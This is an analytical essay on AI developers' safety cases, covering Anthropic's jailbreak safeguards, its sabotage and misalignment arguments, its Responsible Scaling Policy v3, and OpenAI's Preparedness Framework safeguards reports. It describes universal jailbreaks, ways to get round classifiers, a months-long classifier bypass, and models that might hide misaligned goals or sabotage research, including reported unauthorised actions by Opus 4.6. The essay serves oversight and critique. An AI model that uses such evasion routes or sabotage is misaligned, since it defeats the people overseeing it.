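With only eight people per group, the lack of a significant difference between the jailbreak and internet groups doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The gap between the jailbreak and unprotected groups is better evidence for the safeguards. Technical problems at the start may explain part of that gap, but the jailbreak group also had three days to finish, one more than the other groups. The trial is valuable because it measures help to a novice, which a count of blocked prompts can't do, but it tested only one jailbreak and assessed only written plans.

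### How fast Anthropic can repair a jailbreak

To test rapid remediation, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and divided them by date. It had a language model write many variations on the older attacks, trained a classifier on those, and tested it on the newer attacks. The newer attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, although deploying it can take days. The retrained classifier also blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in one advanced biology set, up from 17.9%.

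This supports the claim that Anthropic can repair a jailbreak quickly once it knows about it. The criterion also requires Anthropic to find jailbreaks promptly, and for that it relies on the bounty, the monitors and the hired firms. Anthropic calculates that a skilled tester who needs 50 hours to find an excellent jailbreak would earn $520 an hour at the bounty's top rate. That should attract people who want money, but it does nothing to attract someone who wants to use the jailbreak.

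### The remaining risk

Anthropic expects a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. This is the report's closest measure of residual risk. Anthropic doesn't show how it reached this figure or explain why that level of availability would be acceptable. It says only that it would probably notice if jailbreaks were available far more often, and would then consider more burdensome measures.

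One day in ten is about 36 days a year, and the danger depends on how those days are distributed. A novice who needs advice for weeks would keep losing access if each jailbreak lasted a day, but might finish much of the project if one lasted 36 days. He could also ask his questions quickly while a jailbreak works and save the answers. Anthropic would reply that he can't know in advance what will go wrong in the laboratory. That seems right for much of the work, but the company isn't confident about how much a novice could gain from a short period of access.

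Anthropic then goes through the other ways an attacker might get lasting help:

- He finds a jailbreak himself and keeps it secret.
- He buys one on a black market.
- He obtains or steals a trusted customer's exemption.
- He steals the weights.
- Somebody else steals the weights and makes an unprotected copy widely available.
- He asks only innocent-looking questions and pieces the answers together.

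Anthropic judges each of these six unlikely and gives a short reason. A secret jailbreak, for instance, would have to stay unknown to every bounty hunter and everyone who posts jailbreaks online. The reasons are plausible, but none comes with an estimate, and Anthropic doesn't consider how likely it is that at least one of the six will happen. It dismisses the innocent-looking questions because it designed the classifiers to block such attempts, which isn't evidence that they do.

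To address theft of the model weights, Anthropic relies on the ASL-3 security standard, which it covers in its activation report. The company added more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying such large files would take long enough for someone to notice. Another requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Anthropic described these controls but published no results from its simulated break-ins. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in the same month as the launch, also narrowed the standard to exclude theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

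Anthropic concludes that it has met the deployment standard because universal jailbreaks are now significantly harder to develop or obtain. The evidence supports that conclusion well for biological weapons and for attackers who need long-term help. It doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, since Anthropic never states what level of risk would be acceptable. The company promises to reassess the argument at least once a year, and to investigate and act within 30 days if it learns of a change that could seriously weaken the argument.

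### The safeguards since then

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards for its next top models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new and harder tests of these safeguards. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for later models. Version 3 of the policy replaced that process in February 2026. Anthropic returned to the same argument about universal jailbreaks in a Risk Report, which covers how often they had been available and how Anthropic had fixed them.

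Outside testing has been fairly encouraging, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in its July 2026 comparison. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released the same month, Anthropic says the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5.

The models have changed more than the safeguards' test results have. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. The 2025 argument was about a novice who struggles to find a jailbreak and can't do much with one that produces faulty answers. A well-resourced group could hire a skilled jailbreaker for 50 hours, and its own experts would need fewer answers from the model and could correct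 the faulty ones. Neither the public challenge nor the trial with 24 novices tested the safeguards against such a group.

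## Anthropic's affirmative case on misalignment and the Risk Reports that followed

Anthropic's 2025 argument about weapons dealt with people who might misuse a model. Its policy also covered the danger of a *misaligned* model, one that pursues goals nobody intended. If such a model did much of a company's AI research, it could corrupt the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic calls these harmful acts *sabotage*.

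### The clause and its missing list

A model reached Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic could rule this out by showing that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to apply the ASL-3 security standard to any model past the threshold and to write an affirmative case on misalignment. The case would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would cover the model's capabilities, the evidence about its alignment, safeguards such as monitoring, and the overall reasoning. In the text of version 2.0 in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic only expected that such a case would be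 needed, but it called for a "strong" case, made with accountability for both the reasoning and the implementation. Neither phrase is in version 2.2.

Apart from security, Anthropic named no safeguards for the AI R&D-4 threshold. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that the threats at this threshold mostly involve AI systems carrying out sabotage internally, without anyone stealing the weights. Protection against theft does little to prevent this. Nobody knew which measures would work against a model that might interfere with them. Anthropic also came to regard a fixed list of controls for future models as "overly rigid".

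A safety case for biological misuse tests whether known safeguards are strong enough. For misalignment, Anthropic also had to work out what the safeguards should be. And because the policy never defined "acceptable levels", Anthropic would set the standard for those safeguards too.

### Three sketches of what the case might contain

In November 2024, a post on Anthropic's alignment research site sketched three arguments that a hypothetical developer could make after its model triggered warning tests for sabotage. The developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of sabotage, so it has to show that the model won't sabotage the organisation's work, behave differently in testing than in use, or undermine the procedures meant to supervise it. Ordinary tests can't establish this, because a model with these abilities could distort the tests too.

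One sketch relies on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. The developer looks for internal patterns linked to deception or harmful plans and monitors for them while the model is in use. To test the method, one team deliberately builds models that misbehave and another tries to catch them. But a pattern for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" would probably also appear when the model writes a story about Voldemort. Accidental misalignment may also look different from the kind researchers build.

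Another is a control argument, in which the developer accepts that the model may be malign. The reasoning starts from a simple product:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

If the developer can make the last term small enough, it doesn't need to know how likely misalignment is. But it would probably have to restrict the model to a few well-understood uses. It could also delay a release because its monitoring is too weak, even when there is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous. The argument also stops applying if someone steals the model, because a thief won't keep the monitoring.

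The remaining sketch concerns incentives. Its author knows of no promising way to show in general that a model isn't malign, and instead tries to rule out particular ways that training could make it so. For instance, a model first learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and later training might strengthen a malign one. The developer would study those later stages to show that this doesn't happen. This approach can only cover the mechanisms that researchers have thought of.

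The author concluded that none of the sketches fully deals with sabotage, and estimated that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. The post does not set a limit on acceptable risk or commit Anthropic to anything.

### A trial run

Anthropic tried the idea on Claude Opus 4, which it placed below the threshold. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report on nine representative routes to catastrophe. The "first" in the title is debatable, because Google DeepMind had already published its argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't scheme, but Anthropic's pilot covered more than the model's inability to scheme.

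According to Bowman, current models can already do "quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. He also found that the usual division into arguments from capability, alignment and control was inadequate for today's models, and that real deployments imposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. The time the case took is also a problem, because a company that releases a new model every few months can't spend six months arguing about each one unless most of the argument carries over.

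### The threshold Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, having promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to do so for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

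Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. For Opus 4.6, the company decided that a partly subjective assessment was enough to rule out crossing the relevant threshold, but it still wrote most of the documentation that a crossing would have required.

Formally crossing the threshold would have changed little in practice for this model, which already ran under ASL-3. But it would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that the risk was acceptable, whereas a company that volunteers a report can decide for itself what the report must establish.

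### The argument about Opus 4.6

Two weeks later, Anthropic published its first full Risk Report, 104 pages long, which also contains an argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* goes through it in detail. The argument consists of four claims about "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that the model would hold consistently across ordinary use and that could lead to potentially catastrophic sabotage.

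- **Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have such goals.** Earlier models trained in similar ways haven't shown them, and training doesn't include the very long or real-world tasks that might reward seeking power. When researchers tried to create such goals on purpose, they found it hard to do without the result being obvious.
- **Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.** Staff used simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of trial use and outside testing. They did see some unauthorised actions when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.
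- **The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.** It is unreliable on complex tasks, and had only limited success when testers asked it to pursue a hidden side task.
- **The model has limited ability to act on its own, or to reason in ways that people can't read.** The evidence is capability tests.

Anthropic also lists safeguards, including automated monitoring, review of new code and security for model weights. It rates the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible".

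How much the assessment shows depends on whether the model can hide dangerous goals from it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having such goals before testing (all figures here are invented). If the assessment would catch 90% of such models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.5%. But if these models can hide well enough that the assessment would catch only 10% of them, a clean result leaves the chance at about 4.5%, and the developer can't tell from the result which case applies.

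Mowshowitz reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. He accepts the conclusion for Opus 4.6 but thinks it rests mainly on the model's limited abilities, which won't last. He compares this to sitting on a time bomb and working out that it won't go off yet. Much of this affirmative case is therefore an inability argument, like Google DeepMind's, and will weaken as models improve.

He also thinks the definition of the danger is too narrow. A model could do great damage by taking the easiest route to a legitimate goal, or by making a mistake while trying to help, without having a hostile aim that persists across its work. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found the same gap between the broad range of harms feared and the narrower argument about deliberate scheming.

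Anthropic did better than Google DeepMind at explaining when its argument would stop applying. It warned that alignment is very sensitive to the details of training, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to later models. It also listed circumstances that would cast doubt on the argument.

Anthropic's own staff reviewed the sabotage report too. One reader whom Mowshowitz quotes found it striking how critical that internal review was.

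### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the judgement on Opus 4.6. It removed the entry-level researcher threshold and the accompanying clause about an affirmative case. Until then, Anthropic had not declared any model past that threshold.

In its announcement, Anthropic says that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected, and describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but may not have passed it. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models appeared before the trial ended.

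Anthropic had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed a threshold. But a company has trouble persuading others that its model is dangerous when it isn't sure itself, and Anthropic found that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards it had imagined for later thresholds might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". It considered setting later standards that would be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

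These are different problems, and ambiguity alone doesn't justify weakening the commitment. The old policy already required the stricter safeguards in ambiguous cases, and Anthropic reports that it applied them at reasonable cost. Ambiguity mainly hurt its efforts to persuade others. Anthropic dropped the promise to stop because of competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't yet arisen.

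### Company plans, industry recommendations and the pause

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations take the form of a safety case, in which a developer should make a "strong argument" at each threshold that a particular harm won't happen. For misalignment, the developer should argue that its systems won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic says this argument can be simple and rely on limited capability at first, but should later draw on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's tendencies.

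Anthropic's own plan for misalignment is to use its Risk Reports to describe its systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It also expects to keep meeting the industry standard but does not guarantee it. The duty to show that risk is acceptable has therefore become a duty to report the risk, with an expectation that the argument for its acceptability will be strong.

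The new misalignment threshold captures the risk better than the old one, which was based on whether a system could replace an entry-level researcher. The new threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. For instance, a system that writes and reviews most of the code that trains its successor can be dangerous in this way without meeting the old threshold.

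| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What prompts an argument about misalignment | A model can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | Three to six months have passed, or a new model adds significantly to the risk |
| What Anthropic must explain | How it has reduced the risks to "acceptable levels" | The remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it |
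| If the argument is too weak | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | No automatic delay, except in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Outside review of the argument | Input from external experts | Required for the most capable models if the public report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic must now delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for Anthropic means models past its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes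 it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay until it matches their overall level of safety.

Mowshowitz points out that the most likely situation, a close competitor with worse safeguards, is missing. He assumes Anthropic would go ahead in that case. Version 3.4 does include a procedural check for this. If Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must also say so if it considers the absolute risk significant.

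### Does a periodic argument improve on a triggered one?

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case for Opus 4.6 only once it judged that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that judgment, and the tests could no longer settle the question. Reports due every few months avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone deciding that a model has crossed a threshold.

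Risk Reports also have a wider scope. Anthropic has to cover every publicly deployed model, and any internal model whose misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. It must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report, and review past decisions to use risky models internally. If Anthropic had written its argument only once, when a model reached a threshold, it would have had no built-in occasion to record that staff had since stopped doing something the argument relied on.

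Holden Karnofsky, whose primer had popularized if-then commitments and who had since joined Anthropic, defended the change. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original aims didn't depend on ironclad commitments, because safeguards that companies widely practise can influence regulation anyway. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky also sees an advantage in Risk Reports being unable to block a release, because staff are more likely to write candidly about a risk if doing so doesn't threaten the launch.

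That is a real benefit, but it removes the main reason for tying a safety case to a threshold. In the proposals by Pistillo and by Buhl and colleagues, a developer can't proceed if the argument fails. Mowshowitz considers a gate before release the most important omission from version 3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether each Risk Report is adequate and what follows for deployment, but a report may appear months after the models it covers went into use. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. This promise fills much of the information gap but doesn't require the analysis to reach any particular conclusion.

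The other complaint is that Anthropic promises a strong argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz doubts that the company will reject its own arguments once he no longer finds them strong, and he trusts its competitors even less to judge theirs. Anthropic agrees about the remedy, writing that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make such arguments and which arguments are adequate, but it judges its own arguments until a body exists to do this.

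Some critics object more to the loss of the old policy than to the new one. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, includes version 3 among his charges against the company because it abandons the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk.

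Periodic reports are better than triggered cases for learning about a company's risks but worse for restraining the company. Anthropic could have kept both by publishing a report every few months and promising not to deploy a model, internally or externally, whose latest report failed to show acceptable risk. That promise would depend on the level of risk, so ambiguous capability thresholds wouldn't have prevented it. Anthropic would object that keeping the promise would put it at a disadvantage while competitors carried on.

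Version 3 also replaced some commitments with public goals in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and there is early evidence that such goals can work. One goal was to find jailbreaks of Anthropic's biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic set a target date of January 2027, with only "moderate confidence" of success. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026. Anthropic again judged its own success, by comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April.

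### New thresholds, old ambiguity

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after version 3.0, but its threshold for automated AI research remains ambiguous. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. Version 3.4 added that the threshold isn't met if AI tools are dramatically speeding up research but overall progress is constant or slowing. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

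Under the latest definition, AI models could account for half of all progress in AI capabilities without crossing the threshold. Suppose capabilities normally improve by 10 units a year, a shortage of computer chips cuts this to 5, and models doing AI research bring it back to 10. The models would cross the threshold only if they could also replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The remaining promises to delay and the automatic requirement for external review apply only to models past this threshold, so a model could have many opportunities for sabotage before either applied.

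Other revisions strengthened oversight. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction, but allows it to share the fully unredacted report with as few as 200 employees, where previously all regular-clearance staff could read it.

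### The August 2026 Risk Report

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the next major report on 14 August. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Its argument has grown from four claims to eight. In February, Anthropic had mainly argued that Opus 4.6 had no coherent hostile goals. It now distinguishes known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and unknown misalignment that affects everything the model does. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint about the narrow definition.

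Anthropic now relies less heavily on the absence of bad goals. It claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It also argues that its list of threats is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low. Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, may recognise tests more often than it believes, or may change suddenly as they grow. These possibilities would be defeaters for several of its claims at once. Claude contributed a review of the assessment, which is useful for catching errors but is weak evidence about misalignment, because Claude is one of the models that might be misaligned.

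The wording makes the overall risk hard to judge. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 65%, the chance that a model is pervasively misaligned and the safeguards wouldn't stop it is 0.7%. With 5% and 55%, which fit the words about as well, the chance is 2.25%, more than three times as high. Neither figure estimates the overall risk, because a catastrophe would also require the model to attempt serious harm and be able to cause it.

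Anthropic's overall ratings are similarly vague. The company rated misalignment risk "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5 and "low" in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The direction of the change is informative, and a company that wanted only to reassure people would have kept the earlier wording. But version 3.4 doesn't define either rating or attach any consequence to a change between them. Readers could tell whether the change mattered if the commitment stated an acceptance criterion.

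The August report also shows how regular reporting can correct an earlier safety case. According to *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, an article on the Argentine news site San Juan 8, Anthropic disclosed that some traffic from outside vendors that collect human ratings of its models had bypassed the biological classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic rechecked the exchanges and found 1,197 potentially concerning conversations. It manually reviewed those that came from outside and weren't tests of its own defences, and reported no clearly concerning use that gave meaningful help towards a weapon. It still raised its risk assessment, because a safeguard it had thought was active had been off for months.

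The gap opened in the month Anthropic published its Safeguards Report on those classifiers. Even if all the red-teaming figures in that report were accurate, they would not cover traffic that never reached the classifiers. A safety case needs evidence that each safeguard is running wherever the case relies on it, and a periodic report gives staff a reason to keep checking.

Outside review of the misalignment argument has been limited so far. METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October, about two months after the report. Mowshowitz summarises it as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they relied on the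 company's account of its own evidence.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they made minor edits after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews. In the formal reviews described in version 3.4, Anthropic can stop reviewers from disclosing confidential information but can't otherwise restrict what they publish.

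## OpenAI's safeguards reports under the Preparedness Framework

When Anthropic replaced its Capability and Safeguards Reports in February 2026, OpenAI was still using a similar pair of documents. They come from version 2 of the company's threshold policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which notes the parallel with Anthropic in a footnote.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model that reaches High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches Critical opens a route to such harm that has no ready precedent.

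| Area | High | Required at High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external deployment | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
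| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

A model that reaches the High capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. In 2025, OpenAI hadn't specified what those would be, and it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI judged in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical cyber threshold.

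### From test results to a release

Staff run automated capability tests, with indicative pass marks set in advance, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, match each with safeguards, report how well those safeguards work, and assess the residual risk and the limits of their evidence.

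SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards or a narrower release. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision, can do so without consulting SAG, and appoints SAG's members. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may bring in outside testers, but a release doesn't require approval from anyone outside the company.

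In its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. The framework itself contains no number or overall test for this. OpenAI tells staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so they could find that one classifier is too weak, but it states no standard by which the whole set of safeguards could fail.

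OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

These conditions allow a large reduction in safeguards if the competitor's are poor. For example, if the competitor's safeguards stop 10% of attackers, OpenAI could go from stopping 95% to stopping 20% and still be more protective. It could also argue that overall risk had hardly changed, because the attackers it no longer stopped could already have used the competitor's model.

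OpenAI's promise of public acknowledgement is valuable, but it applies only when OpenAI formally adjusts its requirements. SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in every review, so a competitor's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's look sufficient without any formal adjustment to announce.

### Is a Safeguards Report a safety case?

For misuse, OpenAI requires at least one of three claims to cover each plausible known route to severe harm. Staff can argue that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access won't use it to cause such harm.

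For a misaligned model, OpenAI allows five claims, which fit three of the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe:

- **Inability:** the model can't carry out the harm on its own.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model applies human values even in unfamiliar situations, or it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- **Control:** people and other AI systems will catch harmful actions in time, or the model lacks the access and permissions it would need.

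OpenAI also suggests evidence for each claim. To test oversight, for instance, a red team could train a hostile agent and measure how many of its harmful actions the monitors catch.

A report written this way would have most of the parts of a safety case, and at one point OpenAI calls it a "Safeguards case". It would lack an acceptance criterion and an inference from the strength of each safeguard to the size of the remaining risk. Clymer and colleagues use their uplift model for this inference. OpenAI seems to distinguish these reports from safety cases, because its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's "new processes".

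### ChatGPT agent

The first system OpenAI deployed at High in biology was ChatGPT agent, an assistant that browses the web and uses a computer terminal to carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published that July, includes a public summary of the Safeguards Report. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the agent as High anyway because its earlier models were close to the threshold and the agent was a small improvement on them. Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

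OpenAI expected an attacker to need repeated help over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. It trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers to questions about risky biology that also has legitimate uses. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks those for dangerous content and can block it. Staff ban users who seek such content and may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI also set up a bug bounty and a team that repairs jailbreaks.

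The system card gives test results for separate layers. With training alone, the model responded safely to 87.9% of challenging prompts written by biologists. The classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a difficult test set. If these failures were independent, about 2.4% of the most challenging prompts would get a dangerous answer. Someone who needed 60 such answers would have to send about 2,500 requests, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice and ban them.

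OpenAI doesn't make this calculation, and it would understate the risk from skilled attackers. The figures come from different test sets, and a universal jailbreak gets past all the layers together. But the calculation shows how refusals, monitoring and bans could support one another in an argument about residual risk, whereas the public summary lists the safeguards and their scores separately.

Outside testers looked for attacks that would defeat the layers together. UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the testers had internal policy guidance, could read the monitors' reasoning and sometimes worked with individual safeguards turned off, according to OpenAI's later account. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. It thought the agent resisted biological jailbreaks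 better than comparable models, but warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring the model's reasoning could be a single point of failure.

Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* calls UK AISI's work the first case its writer knows of in which a government body directly made a model safer. The work is weaker evidence that the released system was safe enough. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities, nobody knew how hard it would be to find new ones. OpenAI planned to give UK AISI the updated system for more testing, but published the system card before it had the results.

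OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, helped novices. People with a science or technical background outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about making known biological agents, one with ordinary internet resources and one with ChatGPT agent as well. The average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it on one topic, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other.

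OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none. The agent may still have given a moderate benefit, and a one-hour quiz is weak evidence about what a person could learn by asking for months. Unlike Anthropic's trial, the study had no group using an unprotected model, so the safeguards may have kept useful help from the novices, or the agent may not have been much use for these quizzes anyway. Yet OpenAI cites the study as evidence that users are unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from separate harmless-looking answers.

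OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after release. It judged this risk sufficiently minimized because jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who sought dangerous content might lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to discover and fix publicly known jailbreaks. These reasons are sensible, but in the system card OpenAI doesn't estimate how often a jailbreak would be available or say how often would be too often. Anthropic did estimate this, at one day in every five to ten.

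*Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the precautionary classification, the detailed system card and the outside testing as a model for other developers. OpenAI deserves credit for all three. The public could learn from the card what safeguards OpenAI had built and how testers had attacked them, but had to take the word of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that the safeguards were sufficient.

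### GPT-5.3-Codex and its known jailbreaks

OpenAI applied the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the indicative thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. In one test, where models attack simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had High capability in cybersecurity, but it couldn't rule this out, so it activated the safeguards.

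The safeguards largely resemble those for ChatGPT agent, with refusal training, two levels of monitoring and bans. But attackers and defenders use the same skills, so OpenAI let logged-in users do much of the risky work by default and required identity verification from those who did it frequently.

OpenAI's red-teamers found six universal and 14 partial jailbreaks of the reasoning monitor in 1,375 hours. UK AISI developed another universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. It worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI said the jailbreaks from its own red-teaming campaign were "not blocking and will be remediated", which suggests it released the model before fixing them all.

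The other layers may justify that decision, since someone who tries the same forbidden request 200 times gives OpenAI many opportunities to suspend the account. But OpenAI's argument that the risk was sufficiently minimized is about *previously unknown* jailbreaks, and again begins with the claim that they will be hard to find. The card has no comparable argument about the jailbreaks testers had already found. OpenAI also reports that only 24% of the responses the monitor flagged in a difficult test set were truly risky, and acknowledges that false alarms could delay the detection of real attackers.

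OpenAI gives even less evidence that it can prevent theft of the model's weights. Its paragraph on this closely follows the one in the ChatGPT agent card, and still refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent". OpenAI can reasonably reuse safeguards, but the repeated text doesn't show that they are adequate for a model with much stronger hacking skills.

### The missing misalignment report

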